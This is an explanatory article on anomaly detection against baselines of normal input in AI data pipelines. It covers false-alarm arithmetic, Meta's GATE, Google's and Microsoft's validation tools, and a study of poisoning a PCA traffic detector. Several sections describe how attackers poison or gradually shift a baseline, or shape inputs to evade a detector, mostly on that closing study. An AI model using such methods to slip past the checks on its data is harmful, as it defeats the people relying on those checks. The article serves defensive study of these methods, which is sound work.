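# Anomaly detection against a baseline of normal inputs in AI systems

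## What a baseline of normal input is and what it requires

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit an expected pattern. Statisticians were working on it in the nineteenth century, according to *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey whose examples include credit card fraud, tumours on MRI scans and spacecraft faults in sensor readings. Its use in AI systems is more recent. An AI model's input pipeline is the path by which outside data reach it, for training or for use. These data include records, documents, sensor readings, prompts and the results of software tools. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other agencies from four countries, gives a reason for guarding the pipeline: models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

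Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs and regularly retrains it on incoming claims. Over thirty ordinary days, the average claim in each day's batch had a mean of €1,200 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of a day's average from that mean) of €60. Those two numbers are the insurer's baseline, the reference model of normal input against which it compares new input. In other systems, the baseline may be a neural network. The insurer then computes an anomaly score, which measures how far an input, or a batch or sequence of inputs, lies from the baseline. Here the score is the number of standard deviations between a day's average claim and €1,200. The insurer sets the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, at 3.

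Monday's claims average €1,290, which scores 1.5 and triggers no alert. Tuesday's average €1,420, which scores about 3.7, and the insurer gets an alert. The alert gives very little information about the cause, which could be a hailstorm, a software fault that recorded some amounts in the wrong currency, or a garage that submitted inflated claims.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious or corrupted inputs that it misses. Recall is the share of malicious or corrupted inputs that it flags, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually malicious or corrupted, and it is the measure that people reviewing the alerts will notice.

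Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more anomalies through. If daily averages follow a bell curve, an ordinary day scores above 3, in either direction, about once in 370 days, so an insurer that monitors 200 such quantities will get a false alert roughly every second day. With a threshold of 4, it would get one about every eleven weeks, but it would have missed Tuesday's batch. Real data seldom follow a bell curve so closely. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than one in nine of the days used to build the baseline lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it is safer to measure the false positive rate than to derive it.

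### Comparing with normal and matching known attacks

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at SRI International, gave this idea its standard form in computer security. Her paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) started from the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally. Her model used the system's activity logs to build statistical profiles of users' normal behavior, then compared new activity with those profiles. One of the tests she described, which is more or less the insurer's, calculates a mean and standard deviation from past values and raises an alert when a new value is too far from the mean.

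Signature detection starts from known attacks instead of normal input. Its designers decide in advance what an attack looks like, and the detector searches the input for it. Snort, an open-source tool, checks network traffic against a collection of known malicious patterns, and a filter that rejects prompts containing phrases from known attacks does the same for a language model. The method is quick, and its alerts are easy to interpret because each one identifies the pattern that matched. However, it can miss attacks that match none of its patterns. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses a large test of signature detectors commissioned by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply for attacks that the detectors' designers had not met before.

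Detection against a baseline needs no description of the attack, so it can in principle catch new attacks and insiders who misuse their legitimate access. However, it also flags unusual but harmless inputs. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) reports that commercial products rarely rely on a baseline alone and usually combine it with detection based on descriptions of known attacks.

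### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Inputs can be abnormal in different ways, and a detector for one type of anomaly may be useless for another. A point anomaly is a single input that stands out from the rest of the data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a model that reads chest X-rays. Chandola and colleagues call this the simplest type and observe that most research on algorithms had focused on it, although the anomalies that matter in most applications are more complicated.

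A contextual anomaly is a value that is normal in one context and abnormal in another. "Anomaly Detection: A Survey" gives the example of a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly. To find it, a detector needs contextual attributes (here the date) to select the right comparison, and behavioural attributes (the amount) to score. With AI systems, the context may be a weekday, a user or a task. For example, a payroll clerk's request that an AI assistant open the salary file is routine, but the same request from a customer asking about a delivery is alarming.

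In a collective anomaly, a group or sequence of inputs is abnormal although each input is normal by itself. For example, several hundred wrong passwords in a row suggest that someone is guessing, though a single one does not. Similarly, someone who wants to copy a commercial model can send it thousands of queries, any one of which could have come from an ordinary customer. A detector that scores each query separately cannot distinguish these queries from normal ones, however low its threshold.

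Scoring whole batches has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a single anomalous claim. If the insurer receives 500 claims a day, one fraudulent claim of €15,000 moves the daily average by about €28, less than half a standard deviation. The insurer therefore has to decide what to score (a claim, a day, a garage's claims over a month) before it can judge whether a score is high. Axelsson lists this "unit of analysis" among the problems his calculation leaves open.

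### Drift, poisoning and evasion

The data can also change after the baseline is set. Drift is any change over time in the statistical properties of the input. If the price of car parts rises by 15%, the insurer's typical day now averages €1,380, which is exactly the threshold. About half of all ordinary days will then raise an alert, even though there has been no attack.

Poisoning means placing data where a model or a detector will learn from it, in order to change what it learns. The insurer's model and its detector both learn from claims. If a garage's inflated claims enter the model's training data, the model will overestimate repair costs. If they enter the detector's reference data, the baseline will shift towards them and later inflated claims will get lower anomaly scores. A check that protects the model does not protect the baseline if the baseline's data is collected before that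 check.

In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and shapes an input so that the detector scores it as normal. For example, a garage evades the insurer's check if it inflates its claims but keeps the daily average under €1,380. The check still helps the insurer by limiting how much the garage can take, even though it never raises an alert.

Gradual manipulation is poisoning in small steps, each close enough to the current baseline for the system to accept and incorporate it. Each step shifts the baseline slightly, so the next can go a little further than a single act of evasion could.

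The NSA guidance treats drift and maliciously modified data as separate risks. It lists drift only for the stages in which a system is in use, and modified data from the first collection of data onwards. The two have different causes, but they can't be told apart by a score alone. If average claims rise by 1% a month, the cause may be inflation or fraud, and the insurer's two numbers are the same in both cases. Identifying the cause requires other information, such as a price index for parts or a breakdown of the claims by garage.

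### Five requirements

A useful baseline needs representative reference data free of attacks, the context that makes a value normal, an update rule, a threshold that fits the number of alerts people can examine, and a response to alerts.

Reference data come first because mistakes in them affect every later score. The detector will flag normal behaviour that the data leave out and accept attacks similar to any they contain. Even a few attacks can be enough. If three of the insurer's thirty reference days are days of heavy fraud, with an average claim of €2,000, the mean rises only to €1,280, but the standard deviation rises from €60 to about €247 because those three days are so far from the others. This raises the threshold to about €2,020, so a fourth day of the same fraud passes without an alert.

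It is hard to collect baseline data that are both representative and clean. Data from live operation are representative, but according to Rimmer and colleagues, the consensus among researchers is that normal traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless someone cleans it. Cleaning by hand does not scale, and automatic cleaning mislabels some of the data. Synthetic data are clean, but they have to imitate the variety of real behaviour, and few researchers accept a test on synthetic traffic alone as sufficient. The problem is at least as bad for AI, since developers train many models on text and images from the open web, which cannot be assumed to be accurate or free of malicious content, according to the NSA guidance. Some contamination is probably unavoidable. Using statistics that are less sensitive to a few extreme values, such as the median instead of the mean, reduces the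 damage but does not remove it.

Context is necessary because a baseline that pools different situations has to be wide enough for all of them. Pooling Christmas shopping with the rest of the year makes spending $1,000 in July look less unusual than it should. The solution is to keep a separate baseline for each context, such as a seasonal baseline that compares a Monday with earlier Mondays. However, this leaves less data for each baseline. Ninety days of history contain about thirteen Mondays, and if the insurer also separates cities from countryside and cars from vans, many of its baselines will have only a few cases. Chandola and colleagues add that context is hard to define in some applications.

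An update rule decides which new data enter the baseline and which old data leave it. Without one, drift makes the baseline obsolete, but every rule gives something away:

- A rolling window of the last thirty days admits everything, attacks included. A shorter window follows real change faster, but then each day counts for more, so an attacker needs to control fewer of them.
- A rule that admits only data below the threshold keeps out gross attacks and remains open to gradual manipulation. It can also jam. If parts prices jump by 20% overnight, the average day scores 4, most new days raise an alert, and the few that enter the baseline are the ones least like the new prices.
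- Approval by a person can resolve both cases, provided that the person can tell a price rise from fraud and has time to look.

Security researchers recognised early that an attacker could teach an anomaly detection system to treat his activity as normal, which Axelsson names as a standing problem of the method. The NSA guidance calls for repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, under the same security standards as for the original training data. The same reasoning applies to data that enter a baseline, though verifying them can be a lot of work for a system that updates every day.

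### How many alerts are right

The threshold is where a detector meets the people who have to read its output, and here the arithmetic is unkind. Take a system that receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. An average day then looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
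| Normal inputs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

About 1,010 alerts arrive and about 10 of them are right, so precision is about 1%. In general, if *b* is the share of inputs that are malicious (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate,

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would raise the number of true alerts only from 9.9 to ten, leaving precision at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, raises precision to about 50%.

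The base-rate fallacy leads people to expect 99% of a detector's alarms to be right because the detector is "99% accurate". Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it detected 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be right. With 100 false alarms a day, which might seem a manageable number for a security officer, about 2% of alarms would be right.

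Axelsson found no computer security experiments on whether operators keep reading alarms that are often false. He relied instead on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships, which seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. In published tests, anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high to meet his requirement, but this evidence was thin because it came from a single report on two detectors. He also acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. Two decades later, Rimmer and colleagues still found no reliable statistics on how often attacks occur in real systems, and they wrote that an anomaly in network traffic is most probably a false alert. Nothing in the formula is specific to networks, so the argument also applies to prompts or training records wherever attacks are similarly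 rare. It weakens when attacks are more common. If 1% of inputs were malicious, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

For these reasons, it makes sense to base the threshold on how many alerts people can examine. If a team can examine 50 alerts a day out of 1,000,000 inputs, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.005%. The operator finds the threshold that gives this rate on normal data, then measures recall at that threshold. If recall is 60% and there are ten attacks a day, the team will get about six true alerts among 56 and miss four attacks. This may be a poor result, but it is what the system can deliver with that team, whereas the 99% figure was for a detector that produced more alerts than they could read.

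The absence of an alert is also a weak signal. In the first example, it raises the probability that an input is harmless only from 99.999% to more than 99.9999%.

### After the alert

A detector has no effect unless a person or another system acts on its alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when attackers are rare, most alerts are false, so acting on every alert is expensive for an organisation, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules fixed in advance for how to respond to alerts. A detector needs some rule of this kind, and what the rule can achieve depends a good deal on timing.

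Inline flagging happens before the model acts on an input, so the system can block a suspicious prompt or hold back a suspicious record. However, the detector's mistakes also take effect immediately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a system that receives a million legitimate inputs a day and blocks whatever it flags rejects 1,000 of them. Asynchronous flagging happens afterwards, which leaves time for a slower and more careful check, but by then the model may have given the answer or sent the payment. The delay matters less for training data, because a developer who finds a bad batch a day late can often still remove it before the next training run.

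A second automatic check can greatly reduce the number of alerts people have to review. If it clears 99% of the false alerts in the example and keeps 90% of the true ones, about nineteen alerts a day remain, and nearly half of them are true. This works only if the second check uses different information from the first, because otherwise the two will tend to be wrong about the same inputs. Rimmer and colleagues count this kind of automatic checking among the main lines of research on false alerts, and complain that few studies examine why false alerts arise. They think the hardest part of automating the response is describing an anomaly, and why the detector flagged it, accurately enough for anyone to act on it.

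### Why an anomaly is not yet an attack

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, questions the assumption that learning from normal data is a good way to find attacks. It examines why anomaly detectors were so popular with researchers but so rare in working networks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble past examples than things that resemble none. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and wanted mail, then classifies each new message by which group it resembles more. An anomaly detector typically has examples only of normal input, so it has to treat everything else as suspect. That is reasonable only if its picture of normal is close to complete, and network traffic is too varied for that.

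Sommer and Paxson also described a problem they called the semantic gap. A detector flags an input as unusual, but the operator wants to know whether it is an attack. Deciding that requires knowledge that is not in the baseline: what the organisation permits, what its users are doing this week, and what an attacker would gain. To make anomaly detection more workable, Sommer and Paxson advised narrowing the task, deciding which attacks the detector is for, and understanding why the chosen features should reveal them.

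Later evidence mostly supports them. In the research that Rimmer and colleagues review, network attacks lie further from the bulk of the traffic on average, but the two distributions overlap strongly. Some attacks are also common. Scanning for open services, for example, now makes up a large part of background traffic. Rimmer and colleagues still consider anomaly detection indispensable, because attacks keep changing and a detector that knows only old ones will miss new ones. This is a fair argument against relying on signatures alone, but it does not close the semantic gap. Their advice on what to build is close to Sommer and Paxson's. They favour studying the target attack first, even for a detector meant to catch unknown attacks, and point to systems built for one kind of threat, such as those that look for stolen data leaving a network. They think such a detector is quite unlikely to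 catch other kinds of intrusion as well, and suggest that this should perhaps not be the initial goal.

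## Meta's daily data checks for Instagram recommendation models

Meta built GATE to catch engineering faults in new data before it retrains its AI models on them. Meta uses these models for tasks such as recommending content, predicting which users will leave and producing automated replies, and retrains them every few hours or days on the newest data. The published case study of GATE covers Instagram, where the models estimate how likely a user is to click on a recommended item. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain that frequent retraining made a check on the data necessary. A day's data can fill several petabytes and have tens of thousands of features, or columns of input, so some are almost always broken.

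If a new release of the Facebook app has no sound, the audio features are wrong for everyone who has updated, and a model retrained on them adapts to the wrong values. When engineers repair the app, the model's predictions get worse again. Meta tested each retrained model before release on a small share of the data held back from training, but those data came from the same period and probably contained the same fault. Repairs often took longer than the interval between retrainings. Refusing every new model would keep bad data out, but the model in use would soon be out of date.

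Meta's earlier alert notified the engineer on call when a feature's completeness (the share of rows in which it has a value) fell by more than 30%. The alert was wrong so often that engineers silenced it. This is an example of alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false alerts stop reading them. Axelsson could only infer this effect from industrial control rooms. Some engineers improved the alert's precision by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months and the best threshold varied a lot between datasets, so they abandoned the method. When Shankar and colleagues interviewed them about a replacement, the engineers asked for a minimum recall. They did not name a minimum precision, but they had silenced the earlier alert because of its false alarms.

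### How GATE scores a day

GATE compares summaries of days instead of the raw data, which would be far too large. For each feature, it stores six statistics a day:

- completeness;
- the mean;
- the standard deviation;
- the approximate number of different values;
- the share of rows that contain the most common value;
- the Wasserstein distance from the previous day, which measures how far the values would have to move to turn yesterday's distribution into today's.

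GATE then puts these statistics on a common scale by converting each one into a z-score, the same measure as the insurer's anomaly score, using the last seven days as the baseline.

If a feature's completeness averaged 98% over the past week with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and today it is 95%, then z is −6, and GATE uses its absolute value, 6.

Seven days of history are too few to support an alert for every feature with a z-score above 3. Even if daily values followed a bell curve exactly, estimating the mean and standard deviation from seven days would put about 4% of ordinary days beyond 3, compared with 0.3% for a long history. For 20,000 features, that would be about 800 false alerts a day for each statistic. (This is a calculation, not a figure from Meta.) Shankar and colleagues tried a milder version, which added all features' large z-scores into one daily score,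 and still got many false alerts at high recall.

GATE therefore groups features that tend to change together. For example, three features may record whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so a single fault in the video player would affect all three. To find these groups, Shankar and colleagues used about a month of summaries to calculate how strongly each pair of features varied together. They treated the result as a network with features as nodes, then divided it into groups with a standard algorithm called spectral clustering. GATE averages the z-scores within each group, so a fault that affects fifty related features counts once instead of fifty times.

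If one feature in a group of fifty breaks and scores 15 while the others stay normal, it adds only 0.3 to the group's average. Meta often wants this small effect, because a model can usually tolerate losing an unimportant feature. But Shankar and colleagues also write that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, and if that feature is important, grouping could hide the fault.

Each day is now a row of numbers, six for each group. GATE measures the distance between today's row and the row of every earlier day, keeps a fixed fraction of the closest days, and averages their distances. This average is the day's anomaly score, and the system raises an alert if the score is unusually high compared with recent scores. Days known to be faulty do not count as neighbours. (The formula as printed leaves out the good days instead, which must be a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.)

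Leaving out faulty days is a strong rule for updating the baseline, because the evidence comes from outside the data check. A day counts as faulty if the model performs worse after retraining on it. However, the seven-day window used to compute z-scores includes every day, even faulty ones. If yesterday's value was badly wrong and today's is wrong by the same amount, yesterday's value raises the standard deviation so much that today's z-score cannot exceed about 2.4, however large the error. After a week of the same fault, the window contains only faulty values, so the corrected value looks like an anomaly.

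GATE can also help engineers find the cause of an alert by ranking the groups and then the features within them. In one incident, a model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days and nobody knew why. Most of its features had at least one abnormal statistic, so a list of abnormal features was useless. The most abnormal group was mostly audio features, which pointed to a bug involving sound.

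### Weekends and holidays

Earlier methods compared a new day's data with the previous day's, or with all previous data pooled together. An ordinary Monday can look like a fault when compared with Sunday. Pooling avoids this but hides the difference between weekdays and weekends. GATE keeps the days separate, so a Monday only has to resemble some of the earlier days to count as normal.

For example, suppose a feature averages 100 on weekdays and 130 at weekends. Any seven consecutive days include five weekdays and two weekend days, so their mean is always about 108.6 and their standard deviation about 13.6. Every weekday then has an absolute score of about 0.6, and every weekend day about 1.6. A Saturday is far from the Friday before it but close to previous Saturdays, so it raises no alert.

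However, the distance does not depend on the date. If a fault pushed the feature to 130 on a Wednesday, that day would also score 1.6, be close to earlier Saturdays, and probably pass. This is a contextual anomaly, and detecting it would require a separate baseline for Wednesdays, but a month has only four or five of them.

Holidays are harder because they are rare. An earlier holiday with similar behaviour can serve as a neighbour, but the first big holiday after the system starts has no such match. When a holiday is still flagged, earlier ones can help explain the alert. Shankar and colleagues suggest comparing a flagged day with earlier abnormal days, since the closest matches to Thanksgiving may be other holidays.

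### A value that rises every day

Some features always rise, such as the total number of views a video has received. Shankar and colleagues compare each value with the last seven days partly to avoid alerts about such features. The conference version of the paper, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), describes the method as robust to "slower, expected drift over time".

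An alert that compares today's value with the previous seven and has a z-score cut-off of 3 never fires on a feature that rises by the same amount every day. If the feature rises by one unit a day, the previous seven values are one to seven units below today's. Their mean is four units below today's value and their standard deviation is two units, so the z-score is 4 / 2 = 2. A rise of 1,000 units a day gives the same z-score, because the distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both a thousand times larger.

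An invented example shows how this compares with a fixed reference. The feature in the table below had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2 during an earlier, stable period, and then began to rise by 1 a day.

| Days since the rise began | Value | z against the last seven days | z against the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 107 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 130 | 2 | 15 |
| 90 | 190 | 2 | 45 |

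A longer rolling window does not help. For a window of *n* days, the score is √(3(*n* + 1) / (*n* − 1)), which is about 1.8 for thirty days and reaches 3 only when the window is two days long. In real data, random fluctuations move the score, and an occasional day may exceed 3 by chance. The start of a steep rise can also trigger an alert, because the window still contains some stable days until the rise has lasted a week.

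GATE has no cut-off of 3 for single features, but the effect is much the same. If a feature has been rising for weeks, it scored about 2 on those earlier days as well, so today's row is close to theirs. A fixed reference would reveal the rise, but it would also raise an alert every day about the total number of views. An operator could keep both and have someone check the fixed one occasionally to decide which rises are growth. Preferring the rolling window was reasonable for a company whose engineers had already silenced one set of alerts, but it can miss a fault that worsens evenly over several weeks.

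### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022, each with about 30 days of data and at least 20,000 features. They counted a day as faulty if the model's error rose well above its average for the previous week, if its predicted probabilities were too far from what users did, or if users clicked much less than usual. They set three levels of severity, and an engineer checked by hand that the days labelled faulty had real problems.

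They compared GATE and several simpler methods with an earlier method by Sergey Redyuk and colleagues. The earlier method also looks for similar past days, but it doesn't group features or scale each statistic against its own recent history. The main measure in the comparison was precision at 90% recall, meaning precision with the threshold set low enough to catch 90% of faulty days. The comparison also used average precision, which combines the results at all thresholds. The table compares the best of the new methods with the earlier one.

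| | Faulty days, from the mildest to the most severe level | Precision at 90% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 33%, 23%, 17% | 2.9 times as high | 2.3 times as high |
| Second dataset | 59%, 47%, 44% | 1.3 times as high | 0.9 times as high |

GATE had the best precision at 90% recall on both datasets, although a test based on the Wasserstein distance alone matched it at some levels. That test requires repeated resampling, which made it impractical for more than about 10,000 features. GATE took about five seconds to score a day of data, or 50 seconds including the time to group features. These times seem to exclude the separate job that calculates the summaries.

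Faults were unusually common in the second dataset. An alert every day would have been right 44% to 59% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement. Faults this frequent are no longer anomalies, and Shankar and colleagues concede that the earlier method may be preferable if average precision matters most. They found that most of Meta's pipelines had far fewer faults, like the first dataset. Even in the first dataset, faulty days were much more common than the attacks in the base-rate calculation, so GATE's precision would be lower in a system where something goes wrong once a year.

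Thirty days is a very small sample. At the most severe level, the first dataset has about five faulty days, and catching 90% of five means catching all five. The result depends on the one faulty day that looks most normal. If a threshold low enough to catch it also produces five false alerts, precision is 50%, and with seven it falls to 42%. Finding the threshold that gives 90% recall also requires knowing which days were faulty, and an engineer choosing a threshold for next month does not have that information.

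The data come from one summer, without Black Friday or Christmas, so the study provides little evidence of how well GATE copes with the holidays it is meant to handle. It also can't show whether the groups of features remain valid after a year of changes to the app, or how often GATE misses faults that develop slowly. Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alert fatigue among engineers on call, but they don't give the number of alerts before and after. I think the study is good evidence that grouping features improves precision on data like Instagram's, but weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

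GATE was also unreliable for about its first week, when it raised alerts seemingly at random because it had too few earlier days for comparison. Shankar and colleagues suggest using simpler rules in the meantime, such as an alert for a 30% fall in completeness. Engineers had silenced nearly the same rule before. The problem would presumably return whenever a company adds a new data source or discards its old baseline after a major change.

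GATE's purpose was to find engineering faults, and the study included no attackers, which is normal for the field. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) surveys data validation and defences against poisoning as separate topics with separate techniques. GATE's definition of a faulty day would also miss some attacks, because it depends on a visible fall in performance. If someone planted records that changed the model's behaviour in a few chosen cases but left its overall performance intact, the day would count as a good one and join the reference set. An attacker with influence over the data for several weeks could also exploit the steady rise.

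### Rules that engineers approve

Google's TensorFlow Data Validation instead uses a schema as its baseline, which is a written set of rules about what each column should contain. A rule might say that a column holds numbers, is never empty, or takes only certain values. Engineers can write the rules themselves, or the tool can scan existing data and suggest rules for them to approve. Engineers can also limit how much a column may change between batches, for instance by requiring that no payment method's share of transactions move by more than one percentage point.

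In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), Google's engineers warn that errors in the input can cancel out any gains from better training. Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFlow Data Validation*, call for treating data as carefully as algorithms and infrastructure. At Google, a program that recorded the age of web pages in days once switched to hours, so a 30-day-old page had a recorded age of 720. A schema rule with a sensible upper limit would flag many of the new values on the first day, and would still flag them a month later.

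An approved rule keeps the same limit until a person agrees to change it, so bad data cannot shift the limit, and a steady rise eventually crosses it. Maintaining such rules takes engineers' time. Meta already had checks of this kind, but its engineers had to list the features and constraints for each pipeline, often for features that somebody else had created. They could not keep this up as the data changed and colleagues left.

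Developers can't safely approve suggested rules without reading them. In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) took the rules that TensorFlow Data Validation suggested for production data at Microsoft and applied them without human review. The rules raised false alarms on over 90% of text columns, while those suggested by Deequ, a similar tool from Amazon, did so on over 20%. In one example, a column contained dates from March 2019, and the suggested rule allowed only the dates already in the column, so it would have rejected April 1. The comparison is a little unfair to Google's tool, because its documentation strongly advises developers to review the suggestions. But it shows how much the baseline's quality depends on that review, which is a lot of work for a table with hundreds of columns.

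### Constraints generated from past runs

Microsoft's *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to generate the rules without the reviewer. It uses the record that a pipeline running every day or every hour leaves of its usual output. If every past run produced exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with ten rows is probably faulty.

For each column, the system calculates many statistics from past runs, considers a range of possible limits for each statistic, and estimates how often each limit would raise a false alarm. Suppose a column's completeness has averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. By Chebyshev's inequality, limits of 85% and 95% would flag at most 4% of normal runs, and limits of 80% and 100% would flag at most 1%. Tu and colleagues can use tighter bounds on the false-alarm rate for some statistics.

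To find which constraints are useful, the system makes copies of the column and damages them in 60 ways, based on ten common types of fault, such as missing values, a change of units or text shifted into the wrong column. It then repeatedly picks the constraint that catches the most additional faults relative to its false alarms, until it reaches a limit set in advance, such as a false positive rate of 0.1%. The final set is short enough for an engineer to read, typically with two constraints for a text column and three for a numeric one.

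If a statistic has a trend or weekly cycle that makes it unstable over time, the system checks the change since the previous run, or since the same day a week earlier, instead of the value itself. For example, if a website's traffic grows by about 2,000 visits a day, the daily change has a stable baseline of about 2,000. This prevents false alarms about growth, but it also means that a steady rise in the history counts as normal, as it does in GATE.

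Tu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, half of them numeric and half text, over 60 consecutive runs. They used 30 runs of history at a time and made two kinds of test:

- In 60,000 tests of precision, the system received the real next batch, and any alert counted as false. To support the assumption that these batches were sound, Tu and colleagues inspected 100 columns by hand and found no problems.
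- In 40,000 tests of recall, they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data, which the system was supposed to reject.

Auto-Validate-by-History had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 methods, including the Google and Amazon tools, which had high precision but missed many faults. It worked best with 28 days of history and was still competitive with seven days. Checking a column of 100,000 rows took 1.6 seconds on average.

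These numbers are much larger than Meta's, but most of the faults were artificial. A column swapped in from another table is a convenient substitute for a real fault, and some of the replacements may have been too similar to the originals for any method to reject. In a second set of recall tests, Tu and colleagues injected the same ten types of fault that the system had used to choose its constraints, which are easier to detect than unfamiliar faults. They had only three documented incidents from real operation. The system detected all three, which is encouraging, but three incidents are too few to estimate its recall well.

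The method also depends on past data being free of faults. Tu and colleagues consider this reasonable because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. That is fair for faults that appear later, but if a fault is present from the start and the engineers miss it, it becomes part of the baseline. GATE protects better against this by excluding days when the model performed poorly, though this works only where there is a model whose performance can be measured soon afterwards.

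It is hard to say whether Auto-Validate-by-History or GATE would do better at Meta. Auto-Validate-by-History sets its false positive rate for each column, so a rate of 0.1% across 20,000 columns would mean about 20 false alerts a day, while GATE gives one score for the whole day. But checking each column separately would keep a group's average from hiding one broken feature.

### Newer systems

No independent team appears to have published a test of GATE or Auto-Validate-by-History, and no single method has clearly replaced them. More recent work has mostly concerned the steps around detection. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, treats detection as one of six stages, which run from defining what to monitor to responding when something goes wrong. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) proposes a framework for describing a model's context, including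 the larger system in which it operates, but leaves validating the framework in practice to future work. With such a description, Meta's engineers might have learned sooner that the broken features all came from audio.

Another approach is to examine what a system recommends instead of the data it receives. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for product recommendations that takes a sample every four hours and uses a language model to judge whether the recommended products make sense together. The system has run in production for more than six months. In one case, a high rate of alerts about product bundles led engineers to improve the algorithm that created them. This kind of check does not depend on what was usual last week, so it can find a fault that has been there for months. It will miss a fault in the data that has not yet produced a strange recommendation, whereas Meta wanted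 to stop bad data before retraining.

Recent systems still differ in how they update the baseline. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a system that compares live data with a stored reference. When it detects a significant change, it retrains the models and updates the reference to match current conditions. This works for genuine drift, but if a fault caused the change, the update makes the fault part of the baseline unless someone checks the cause first.

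*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its system flags data when a feature's mean or variance is more than three standard deviations from its baseline, when too many values are missing, or when a feature freezes at a constant value. If the problem persists over several consecutive checks, the system returns to the last model known to work. Only data that pass the checks can update the baseline, so that it "cannot drift toward the corruption it exists to detect". This is the right rule for sudden corruption, but gradual change can still shift the baseline, as it can under any rule that admits all data scoring below a threshold. With a seven-day window, a feature that rises steadily is only two standard deviations above its baseline each day, so it passes every check and the baseline rises too.

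## A network traffic detector retrained on manipulated traffic

The GATE study included no attackers. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a different detector, which learns what is normal from recent traffic in a large computer network and looks for floods of traffic. They measured how many floods it missed after an attacker had added traffic to its training data. The detector is far simpler than most AI models, but like Meta's models, it is retrained regularly on whatever data has come in.

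### Traffic patterns as a baseline

In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a victim so much traffic that the victim's service fails. The flood often crosses a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, and the network's operator would like to detect it there. The operator can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but not the traffic in each flow, which is everything that enters the network at one particular point and leaves at another. A flood in one flow can therefore go unnoticed among the other flows on the same links.

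Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, proposed a detector that needs only the link totals. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. PCA subtracts the average, then finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction in which the remainder varies most, and so on.

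Suppose a network has two links, and link A always carries twice as much traffic as link B. At night they carry 100 and 50 units, and by day 200 and 100. On a graph, these readings lie on a straight line, which is the main pattern. If both links carry 100 units, separate baselines would miss the anomaly because each value is ordinary for its link. But the point is about 45 units from the line, and the anomaly score is the square of that distance, here 2,000.

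The test data came from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2. Abilene had 12 connection points and 15 two-way links between them. Each two-way link counts as two virtual links, and each connection point adds an entry link and an exit link, for a total of 54. With a measurement every five minutes, a week of data has 2,016 rows of 54 numbers. Four patterns were enough to describe most of the variation. A measurement's anomaly score comes from the part that these patterns leave unexplained.

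Because traffic drifts, the operator refits the patterns every week, using the previous week's data.

### One week of added traffic

An attacker who plans a flood for next week can add a smaller amount of traffic along the same flow this week. PCA finds the patterns with the largest variation, so if the added traffic makes that flow vary more, one of the main patterns tilts towards the flow. In the two-link example, the line would turn until the reading of 100 and 100 lay close to it. When the flood arrives, the patterns account for much of it, so the score stays low.

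On clean data, the detector's false negative rate was 4%. It doubled when the added traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 4%, and reached 24% when the volume rose by 10%. Using more than four patterns did not help.

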